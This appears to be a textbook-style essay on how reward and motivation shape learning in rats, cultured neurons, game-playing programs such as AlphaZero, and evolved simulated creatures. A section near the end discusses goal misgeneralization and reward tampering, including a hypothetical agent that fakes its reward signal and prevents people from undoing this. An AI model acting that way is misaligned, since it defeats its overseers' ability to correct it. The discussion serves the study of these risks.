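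Textbooks have often oversimplified the result. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found recurring errors. These included the claims that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories cannot explain the experiments, and that B. F. Skinner, the best-known behaviourist, thought reinforcement was necessary for learning. Croake also attributes this view to Skinner.

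It is reasonable to conclude that rats can learn a layout without food, water or pain, although nobody can prove they learn it without any reward. This lack of proof matters less than it seems to, because if people can always propose one more unseen reward, the theory that learning needs reward can't be refuted, but it also no longer predicts which experiences will teach an animal something.

### Knowing the way and wanting to go

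Even the least successful type of experiment helps separate learning from motivation. Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a maze with water on one side and food on the other, then made them hungry. The rats kept going to the water, as if they had never learned where the food was.

In 1951, Walker trained thirsty rats in a similar way until 95 per cent of them chose the path to the water. He then took the water away and kept running them, still thirsty, for seven days, until they chose each side half the time. When he made them hungry, they went to the food side significantly more often than chance. They had learned where the food was while they had no use for it, and the habit of going for water had hidden this. In Christie's experiments of the same period, rats trained while hungry could later find water when thirsty, but rats trained while thirsty had trouble finding food when hungry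 unless they had first explored. A strong need may therefore limit what an animal notices as well as determine what it does.

Learning how the world works is therefore a different process from being moved to act on that knowledge, and an experimenter can change one while barely affecting the other. A meal on day 11 changed the behaviour of Tolman and Honzik's rats much more than their knowledge of the maze. But knowing a maze does not give a rat a reason to go to any particular place in it. A hungry rat can use the same map to find food, a thirsty one to find water and a frightened one to avoid both. Something else has to determine the destination, and in rats evolution supplied hunger, thirst, fear and probably curiosity.

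A map also helps an animal pass the blocked-route test. In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 new paths spreading out like the spokes of a wheel. The most popular path ran to within about four inches of where the entrance to the food box had been. The rats may have been reaching a goal by new means, but a lamp near the food had shone along the last stretch during training, and they could have steered by it much as Walter's tortoises did. The shock experiment is better evidence that rats use what they know in new ways.

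### Neurons connected to Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to train brain cells that, unlike rats, had no body and so could not be fed or hurt in any ordinary way. The team, led by the Australian company Cortical Labs, grew a single layer of neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and called the system DishBrain. Some cultures came from the brains of mouse embryos, at about 800,000 cells to a chip, and others from human stem cells.

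The game was a simplified Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. Which electrode was active depended on the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Other electrodes recorded activity in two sets of "motor" areas. The paddle moved up if the first set was more active and down if the second was. The game existed only in the computer that linked the cells' output to their next input.

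What happened after each hit or miss was the training signal:

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where and when | All eight electrodes together, at regular intervals | Random electrodes at random times |
| Voltage | 75 millivolts | 150 millivolts |
| Pulses per second | 100 | 5 |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a 4-second pause |

After a hit the game carried on, whereas after a miss the ball restarted in a random direction.

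Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 across 399 sessions. Their main measure was the average rally, the number of hits before a miss. Both mouse and human cultures had significantly longer rallies in the later period, when they also outperformed every control group. The controls were chips containing only nutrient fluid, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Neither these controls nor kidney cells, which do not fire as neurons do, improved. The noise-driven paddle moved more than the cultures' paddles did, so more movement alone does not explain the cultures' improvement.

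The improvement was modest, and the researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The human cultures began worse than most of the controls, so part of their gain only made up for a poor start, although they finished slightly ahead of the mouse cultures. The learning did not reliably last from one session to the next.

A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual signals, while others received silence after a miss, for the same length of time, before the ball restarted in a random direction. A third set received no feedback, so after a miss the ball bounced off the back wall and play continued. All three sets still received the ball's position, but only the cultures with the usual signals improved over time. Those with silence did better than those with no feedback, but by a smaller margin than those with the usual signals. To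 improve, the cultures therefore needed input that depended on what they had just done, as well as information about the ball.

### Prediction or punishment

Kagan and colleagues chose random pulses because of the *free-energy principle*, not because neurons were known to dislike them. This theory, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper, holds that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were trying to avoid surprise. Surprise is defined as −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the system's model of the world gives to an input o. If each pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its location carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, while a burst that always arrives at all eight together carries none.

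A system usually can't calculate surprise directly, so it is supposed to reduce a quantity that is never smaller:

F = −log p(o) + D

F is the free energy. D is never negative, and measures how far the system's beliefs about what caused the input are from the best beliefs it could have, given that input. A "belief" here is a set of probabilities that the system's state encodes, and need not be conscious.

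A system can lower F by improving its beliefs, which amounts to learning how the world works, or by acting so that its inputs match its predictions. When a culture playing Pong misses the ball, it receives random pulses that no model can predict. It can avoid them by hitting the ball, so the cells should come to hit it more often. On this account, F explains both what a system learns and what moves it to act, which Tolman had treated as separate.

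Some measurements fit this explanation. The entropy, or average surprise, of the cells' activity was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses. But it rose even higher after silence, although the cultures learned less with silence than with the pulses. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but not conclusive.

One could object that the random pulses were a punishment, because they followed an action and made it rarer. The signal after a miss also had twice the voltage of the signal after a hit and lasted 40 times as long, and the researchers expected it to force cells to fire whatever state they were in. The cultures may have been avoiding a strong disturbance, and its unpredictability may have mattered little.

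The silent sessions do not settle the question, because they removed the burst after a hit as well as the pulses after a miss. A better experiment would give both signals the same voltage, length and number of pulses, and vary only their regularity. If cultures learned just as well to avoid a strong, perfectly regular signal, that would be evidence against the free-energy account. Learning only when the signal was irregular would support the account. The law of effect alone would not predict that result, because it does not specify which events an animal or a dish of cells will find unpleasant.

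Kagan and colleagues also mention a more mechanical explanation. Rapid, regular stimulation can strengthen the connections between neurons, while irregular stimulation may disrupt them. A hit would then tend to fix the pattern of connections that had just produced it, and a miss would tend to break up the pattern behind it. This explanation doesn't require the neurons to model the game or prefer predictable stimulation. It is close to how the pleasure and pain signals worked in Turing's 1948 machine.

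The free-energy account also has a general difficulty, the dark-room problem. If animals wanted only predictable input, they would find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston replies that evolution has given animals expectations of being fed, warm and active, so starving in the dark would surprise them. But an expectation that an animal acts to fulfil, and keeps even when it proves false, functions as a wired-in preference. The theory may describe motivation in terms of prediction, but something must still determine which outcomes the animal seeks.

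### Criticism and later work

Much of the criticism of DishBrain concerned the words "intelligence" and "sentience". Thirty scientists signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter on why many researchers had reacted negatively to the DishBrain paper while its press coverage was favourable. In comments to the Science Media Centre, one neuroscientist was enthusiastic about the experiment but described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

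Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had not meant to oversell the work. They said they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, which the original paper defines as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They accepted that their introduction had left out earlier research that the critics identified, and proposed that papers in the field include glossaries. The definition is clear enough, but Walter's tortoise with the CORA circuit would arguably meet it too. The word therefore adds nothing to the finding that the cells' activity changed with feedback, and most readers will take it to mean that the cells feel something, for which the experiment provides no evidence.

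Later work has mostly examined how the cultures learn and how quickly. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares them with reinforcement-learning programs in a simplified Pong. Given the same amount of play, the cultures did better. Such programs usually need far more practice, so the result is about speed of learning rather than the level of skill either can reach. Cortical Labs began selling a self-contained version of the system, the CL1, in 2025.

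It is still unclear whether a culture pursues hits as a goal. The motor areas stayed the same throughout the main experiment, so a culture never had to find a different way to produce hits. An experimenter could test this by swapping the "up" and "down" areas halfway through a session, so that the firing pattern that had been producing hits would produce misses. If the culture recovered within minutes, and did so again after other changes to the controls, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal than settling into one pattern that worked.

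## Game programs trained on wins and losses

The neurons playing Pong improved, but nobody could say for certain which part of the feedback had rewarded or punished them. In a reinforcement-learning program, the reward is a number in the code, so anyone can identify it and trace its effects.

### How a reward changes behaviour

*Q-learning* is one of the simplest methods of this kind. Christopher Watkins invented it in a doctoral thesis of 1989 which, according to Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, treated reinforcement learning as learning from rewards and punishments. The program keeps a value, Q, for each action in each situation. Q is its estimate of the return from taking that action and then acting as well as it can. After every action, the program corrects the value:

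new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and "best next Q" is the highest value among the actions now available. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, as before. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the value moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose a program walks down a corridor and receives a reward of 1 for the step through the door at the end and 0 for every other step. The value of every step starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first run, only the last step is rewarded, so its value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second run, the step before it still brings no reward, but it leads to a square where the best action now has a value of 0.5. Its own value therefore rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225, and the value of the last step rises to 0.75.

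| After run | Third-last step | Second-last step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward therefore spreads backwards by one step per run, until moving towards the door is worth more than turning back in every square of the corridor. Turning back from the last square would eventually be worth only 0.81, because it leaves the door two steps away, so the program continues to the door.

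A program that always took the action with the highest value could keep using the first door it found and miss a better one. Programmers therefore make it act at random on some steps, perhaps one in ten. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the values converge on the correct ones if the program keeps trying every action in every situation and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

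This program would fail the experiment that Tolman and Honzik's rats passed. For ten days without food, every correction would be 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0, so it would learn nothing about the maze. The first meal would change only the value of the last step, and its effect would take at least 14 runs to spread back through the 14 forks, whereas the rats needed only one. Q-learning is close to the law of effect, but improves on it by letting an action gain value from leading to a promising place as well as from earning a reward directly.

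### How AlphaZero learned

Chess has about 10⁴⁷ possible positions, by the estimate in *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, so no computer could store a value for each. AlphaZero, which the London company DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a neural network to estimate the value of positions it had never met. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle of four steps:

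1. The network plays both sides of a game. Its settings are random at first, so the early games are nonsense.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead by trying 800 continuations. For every position it reaches, the network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good predictions, or that it has hardly tried.
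3. The program picks a move, favouring the ones that the search visited most.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to predict that result better, and to give each move a probability closer to its share of the search's visits.

Apart from a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large, the quantity that training reduces is:

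loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

In this formula, p is the probability the network gave a move, π is that move's share of the search, and Σ sums over all moves. If the network predicted v = 0.2 in a game it won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A prediction of 0.4 would have reduced it to 0.36. If the search spent 60 per cent of its visits on a move the network had rated at 10 per cent, training on the second term raises that move's probability. The network thus learns to predict the search's results without the slow search itself, and the improved network makes the next search better.

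These programs combine a reward with a loss function. The only outside feedback is a win, a draw or a loss, which the program turns into a target answer that the network can learn from directly.

Turing objected that reward carries too little information to teach much. The result of a chess game, which can be a win, loss or draw, carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, so the results totalled at most 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes. It made up for the limited information partly by playing far more games than any person could, and partly by using the rules to search ahead, which revealed many consequences that the results alone did not.

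AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. It took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and 34 for Go. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

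Chess players complained that the conditions, including a fixed minute per move, had handicapped Stockfish. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a longer match at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also beat a version of Stockfish with a strong opening library. Stockfish has since added a neural network, so these results don't apply to its current version, but they showed that a program could reach that level without examples of human play.

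### What the designers still wired in

AlphaZero began with no chess strategy, but its designers supplied the rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game. They also supplied the search method, the network's design, input grids that match the board, and a list of 4,672 ways to describe a chess move. They chose the reward, scaled the random element in AlphaZero's play to the typical number of legal moves, and declared very long games drawn.

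Its successor, MuZero, replaced part of this, the rules inside the search, with a second network that learned from experience what would follow each move (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of moves, inside the search | Wired | Learned |
| Legal moves, inside the search | Wired | Learned |
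| End of the game, inside the search | Wired | Learned |
| Legal moves in the actual position | Wired | Wired |
| Search method and network design | Wired | Wired |
| Reward | Wired | Wired |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same method set a record for average score across 57 Atari video games, where the reward was the points scored.

MuZero's internal model had to predict only three things: the next reward, the eventual result and the move that the search would choose. It was not a map in Tolman's sense, because nothing required it to represent the whole board. In a maze without food, every reward and result would have been zero, so MuZero would probably have learned little more about the layout than Q-learning. It could plan, as Tolman's rats seemed to, but what it learned depended on what had earned reward.

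A chess opponent blocks every plan it can, so each game works like the blocked-route test. AlphaZero kept finding other ways to win, so it had a goal within chess. That goal was partly wired in, because even after training, its search counted every checkmate it reached as a win or a loss. It had no goal beyond the board, because it could not represent anything else.

### The claim that reward is enough

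Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) drew a much larger conclusion from such programs. Silver had led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton was a co-author. Their paper, *Reward is enough*, proposes that all the abilities of intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They also conjecture that a powerful reinforcement-learning agent in a rich enough environment would in practice develop those abilities.

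The best example in "Reward is enough" is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent must recognise pebbles and pick them up, and to collect very many it might also have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or found a company. Nobody would have to reward language or planning separately, because in a complicated world they help the agent get pebbles. The choice of reward might therefore matter little, since many different rewards would require the same abilities.

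"Reward is enough" accepts that some environments demand innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. But no animal could be born with everything it might need to know about both the Arctic and Africa, and the longer and more varied its life, the more it has to learn.

"Reward is enough" also argues that other signals fall short. Prediction helps a system understand its experience but does not give it a way to choose actions. Copying people limits a system largely to what people already do, and a large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The paper does not guarantee how quickly an agent would learn. Course slides from McGill University call it a thought experiment, which fairly describes its argument about pebbles.

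### Circularity and hidden assumptions

Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, replied in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the argument is circular because intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, success at goals is measured by reward, and maximising reward is then used to explain intelligence. Roitblat compared this to the explanation given by the doctor in Molière's play, who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

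That objection is strong against the claim that intelligence "can be understood" as serving reward, because an observer can invent a reward to fit almost any behaviour. It is weaker against the conjecture, which experiments could refute. AlphaZero is modest evidence for the conjecture, because it rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings even though its reward depended only on the result of the game.

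Roitblat also objects that reward selects among alternatives but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that piling up the stones was not allowed. Its designers had already reduced the problem to choosing among listed moves, and on this view most of the intelligence lay in that reduction.

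The objection is right about AlphaZero, and the list of what its designers wired in supports it. But selection can build more than the objection implies. The designers supplied single moves, and AlphaZero developed its own forty-move plans for giving up a piece and recovering the loss much later. A general system would also have to find its own way of describing a new problem. MuZero's learned model is a step in that direction, though only within games whose observations, actions and rewards people had already defined.

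### Can one number hold several aims?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept the use of reward but object to relying on a single one. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and a robot has to balance speed, safety and cost. Silver and his co-authors had anticipated this objection, arguing that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of aims. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot produce every sensible compromise.

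Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes. The fast route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the safe route scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the middle route scores 4 for each. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the three totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so the middle route never has the highest total, although many people would choose it. The robot would choose it if each route were scored by the lower of its two numbers. That score is still a single number, but the robot can calculate it only at the end of the route, and it is not a sum of rewards earned along the way. Some priorities, such as putting safety strictly first and using speed only to break ties, may not fit on any single numerical scale.

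Separate rewards would also help an agent adapt when its needs change, as Walker's rats did when they went from thirsty to hungry. A program whose only reward is a single number for finding water cannot learn the value of food. If it also recorded a separate reward for food, it could change its priorities without starting again.

Animals' drives also work on different timescales, since pain requires action within a second and hunger can wait for hours. An animal can take only one action at a time, so its brain must compare the drives somehow, but comparing them at the moment of choice does not require learning from a single combined signal. The criticism therefore applies more to a single reward than to reward itself, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that one reward could be enough for knowledge and imitation.

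Bowling and colleagues identify more exactly which goals no reward can express. One of their axioms is independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you must also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. Goals with a limit attached can break this rule. Suppose a haulage firm wants the highest profit it can make while keeping its average emissions at 10 or less:

| Plan | Profit | Average emissions | Allowed? |
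|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 12 | No |
| Even chance of A or C | 2.5 | 7 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 4 | 8 | Yes |

Plan C makes no profit and has emissions of 4. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. If A and B are each combined with an even chance of getting C instead, both mixtures are within the limit, and the firm prefers the one containing B. No reward can reproduce that reversal, so a firm that wanted to train a program on this goal would have to change the goal or enforce the limit separately.

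Reward can teach some goals once the agent has more information. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1, and its designer wants a steady total above all. The agent should add 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step can teach this only if the agent also observes the earlier number. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for a large class of goals, but not for everything a person might sensibly want.

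### Silver and Sutton since 2025

Silver and Sutton restated their case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), arguing that learning from human text was approaching its limits and that future systems should learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. They said rewards should come from measurements of the world, such as a pulse rate, an exam mark or the strength of a material, rather than a person's judgement of whether an action looks good. A health assistant might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward, and adjust the combination when the user says they are unhappy with the results.

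Their main example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 human proofs and produced some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Even AlphaProof began by imitating human proofs, so it is better evidence that reward can take a system beyond human examples than that reward is enough by itself. Developers now apply a similar method to language models.

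Silver's group also replaced the hand-written learning rule with a learned one. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues let many agents play many games, and adjusted the agents' learning formula towards versions that earned more reward, instead of writing a formula like the one for Q. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on Atari games, and did well on games that had not been used in the search. The researchers still supplied the games, the rewards and the procedure for improving the rule.

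In early 2026 Silver left DeepMind and founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build systems that learn from experience. Sutton is working on a design called OaK (Options and Knowledge), in which an agent sets itself smaller problems, such as reaching a place with some interesting feature. It learns a skill for each problem, learns what that skill does, and uses its skills to plan. The agent would choose many goals that nobody listed for it, but they would serve a single reward. OaK is still largely a plan, because it needs networks that can keep learning for years without losing what they learned earlier.

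### Curiosity without a score

An agent can also explore with no points, wins or losses. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that a program could reward itself for finding things it could not yet predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues put such an agent in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* One network predicted what the game would look like after each action, and the size of its error became the reward:

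curiosity reward = (predicted next view − actual next view)²

The agent's reward grows with its error, so it gets almost no reward for a corridor it has crossed a hundred times and a large one for an unopened door. Although it received nothing for making progress or surviving, it learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level, because new scenery lay further on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). The agents tended to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. An observer might have taken this avoidance for a wish to survive. When curiosity drove both players in Pong, neither tried to win, and the rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

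In the same experiments, when the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random, the unpredictable pictures could hold its attention and keep it from exploring. This is the reverse of the dark-room problem, since a system that seeks only surprise should stay in front of a noisy screen. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the agent for improving its predictions. If practice reduces the agent's prediction error for a new door from 0.8 to 0.3, it gets a reward of 0.5. It gets no reward for watching random pictures, because they stay as unpredictable as before.

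Curious agents therefore need no score from outside, but they still learn from reward. A programmer wrote the formula that turns error into a number, and the agent learns to increase that number, just as AlphaZero learned to win more often. Silver and colleagues also accept that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal and still serve that goal.

### What reward leaves behind

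The reward usually stops when training does, and the system may then pursue something the reward did not measure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which a character moves from left to right, jumping over pits and monsters. The agent received a reward only for touching a coin, which in training always lay at the far right of the level.

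The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and jumped the pits, but it commonly ran past the coin to the end of the level. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it had apparently learned the wrong goal. The reward was correct throughout training, but touching the coin and reaching the end had happened together in every training level, so no reward could have favoured one over the other. Which goal the agent learned depended on something else, such as which was easier for its network to detect. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

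CoinRun is weak evidence of a goal, because running right and jumping over obstacles could be a reflex, like those of Walter's tortoises. The team found stronger evidence when they trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Each new maze required different turns, some leading away from the corner. The mouse was reaching the same outcome by new means, so it had acquired a goal that the team had not intended.

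In a third game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected far more than they could use. Keys were useful only for opening chests, but training had led the agents to pursue them much as they would a final goal.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave a general explanation in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish nearby, pick it up". The robot has never pressed the button, so no computation aimed at the button has grown stronger. The robot may end up pursuing clean floors, full bins or something stranger, but there is no particular reason to expect it to pursue reward. Similarly, many people avoid cocaine because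 they know it would be intensely rewarding and they care about other things.

Turner and colleagues later examined a network like the mouse's, trained with the cheese near the top right-hand corner. This mouse sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, and was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close. The researchers could draw the mouse towards other places by changing a single number inside the network. Its behaviour looks more like the result of several competing tendencies than of one goal of maximising reward.

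One reply to Turner is that some programs are designed to aim at reward. MuZero predicts the reward of each line of play and searches for the highest. Turner's argument was mainly about agents that do not plan this way, but part of it applies to MuZero too. If someone disconnected the scoring computer after training, MuZero would play exactly as before, because it searches for outcomes that its network predicts will be rewarded and has no means of seeking the reward signal itself.

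Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made a stronger reply in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the theory that reward depends on the number on the box and the theory that it depends on whatever number the camera sees. A capable planner could test this by holding a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward rose, the agent would have a strong reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from taking it away.

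This follows if the agent treats reward as evidence about what it should maximise, plans far ahead and loses little by running such experiments. Turner rejects the first condition. A robot that had come to care about clean floors could fully understand the camera and still leave it alone, because holding up a piece of paper would not clean the floors.

Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) that long training favours systems that aim at reward, because the people who give rewards make mistakes. Whenever they reward something that only looks good, a system that aims at reward earns more than one that aims at what they wanted, and training strengthens that aim. The coin experiment suggests that training does not favour either of two goals while they earn the same reward. Cotra's argument would therefore apply only where reward and the intended result differ, and only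 if the system has tried behaviour that exploits the difference.

Experiments on small game agents cannot settle which of these views is right. An agent in CoinRun has no access to the computer that keeps its score and no concept of being in training, so it could not aim at reward even if training favoured doing so. Testing the views requires a system that can understand how people reward it and has some way to interfere with that process.

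## Simulated creatures that evolve without a reward signal

Every program in the previous section learned from a number, even the curious ones, which calculated it from their own errors. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated world in which no program receives such a number or learns during its life. Aaron Walsman, who led the work at Harvard's Kempner Institute, explains that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation" (John, 2026, *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*).

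### A game with births and deaths but no score

Researchers often describe a reinforcement-learning problem with several players as a *stochastic game*. The description lists the players, the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability of each next state, and a reward function that gives every player a number at each step. Bejjani and colleagues replace the reward function with a population function, Γ, and call the result an *ecological game*. For each state of the world, Γ lists the living agents and their parents, without scoring the agents. Births and deaths can be worked out from these lists.

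The world is a grid of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells, with land and water. An agent needs water, energy and biomass, which its body is made of. Every action uses some energy and water. The water flows back downhill, energy grows slowly on biomass lying in the open, and the total biomass never changes. An agent that runs out of any of these resources quickly loses health, and agents that avoid this eventually die of old age. A dead agent's resources drop into its cell, where other agents can eat them.

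Each agent's actions come from a neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers, or weights. The network has no memory, so an agent acts only on what it senses at that moment. The first agents have random networks. To reproduce, an agent must gather enough biomass for a second body. The child appears behind its parent with a copy of the parent's network, with a small random change to every weight.

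### Foraging inland and hunting by sight

One of the worlds is a beach, where food may lie on land but agents have to return to the sea for water. In one run, agents could sense only their own condition and the contents of their cell. They multiplied in the water, and some wandered ashore, failed to find the way back and died. Their deaths moved biomass from the sea to the land, where the amount had nearly doubled by step 50,000. The sea could no longer feed the population, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

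Another run, with agents that also had a compass, began the same way. At about step 150,000, however, some agents started walking inland, eating and walking back to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this *mining*, and they count it as having happened when the biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak. They ran each condition four times:

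| Cells per side | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

When creatures had a compass, mining could appear in a world of any size, but it appeared reliably only in worlds with at least 256 cells per side. Without a compass, mining appeared on the beach only once, in the largest world.

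To study hunting, the researchers used an ocean world and let agents attack. Some agents could see a square of 7 by 7 cells around them, while the others had only the compass and the simpler sensors. In worlds 512 cells wide, the averages were:

| | With vision | Without vision |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 16,345 | 7,323 |
| Share of all biomass inside agents | 37% | 19% |
| Actions spent moving | 26% | 42% |
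| Actions spent eating | 53% | 40% |
| Actions spent attacking | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Kills per attack | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The agents with vision wandered less and ate more. They attacked less often, but their attacks were twice as likely to kill. In the largest world their population averaged about 63,000. A view of 3 by 3 cells was little better than none, and 9 by 9 was no better than 7 by 7.

The number of kills per attack is an imperfect measure of skill, because one attack kills every agent in a block of nine cells. In one smaller world, blind agents averaged 1.07 kills per attack. The researchers found that such high rates sometimes came from crowding, because even a badly aimed attack then killed plenty of agents. The difference in foraging is therefore better evidence that the agents evolved to use their sight.

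### Why large worlds did better

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds succeed only because they allow more attempts. They compared 4 beach worlds of 512 cells per side with 64 worlds of 128 cells per side, so that both sets had the same total area, and started both with the same total number of agents. With a compass, mining evolved in all four large worlds and no population there died out, whereas many of the small populations died out before 2 million steps.

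In a small world, a few unlucky deaths or a harmful mutation can wipe out the population before a useful behaviour evolves. A larger world gives the population room to recover, and successful variants take longer to spread across it, so different strategies coexist for longer. In a larger set of 192 runs, populations in the small worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the large ones.

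### What the designers still wired in

Without a reward signal, the researchers still had to choose the sensors, the network design, the terrain and the rules of survival. They also supplied the possible actions, which included eating each resource, attacking and reproducing. Since eating was already available, evolution only had to produce networks that selected it at the right time. Populations died out when the researchers made mutations ten times smaller or larger.

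*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) tested how much support evolution needs without an explicit fitness score. Evolution stayed active in 7 of 12 runs, though the creatures' complexity stopped growing in all seven. One mechanism made the world harsher or milder to keep enough creatures alive, and another brought back old genomes when variety fell. Removing either mechanism raised the failure rate from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent. Genesis also compared creatures on energy efficiency and other qualities to decide which survived, so some of the designer's preferences remained.

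It is also unclear whether the miners had a goal. An agent with no memory could mine by going inland when it carried plenty of water and going back when it ran low, as Braitenberg's vehicles turned towards a lamp. Results from other terrains fit this explanation. On an island or a narrow strip of land, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, agents with a compass mined in every run. Around a lake, where no fixed direction always leads to water, they mined in only two of four runs.

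Nobody blocked the miners' route to test whether they had water as a goal or only followed their compass. An earlier project, *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), used a method that would suit such a test. It evolved agents in a large "natural" world, then moved selected ones into small "lab" worlds to find out what drove their behaviour. A lab world for miners could have a wall between the food and the sea, with a gap some way along it. An agent that only followed its compass would mostly push against the wall, while one that had water as a goal should look for a way round.

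### Is fitness a reward by another name?

One could object that offspring were the agents' reward. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, describes evolution as "a kind of reinforcement algorithm" whose signal is the number of offspring an individual produces.

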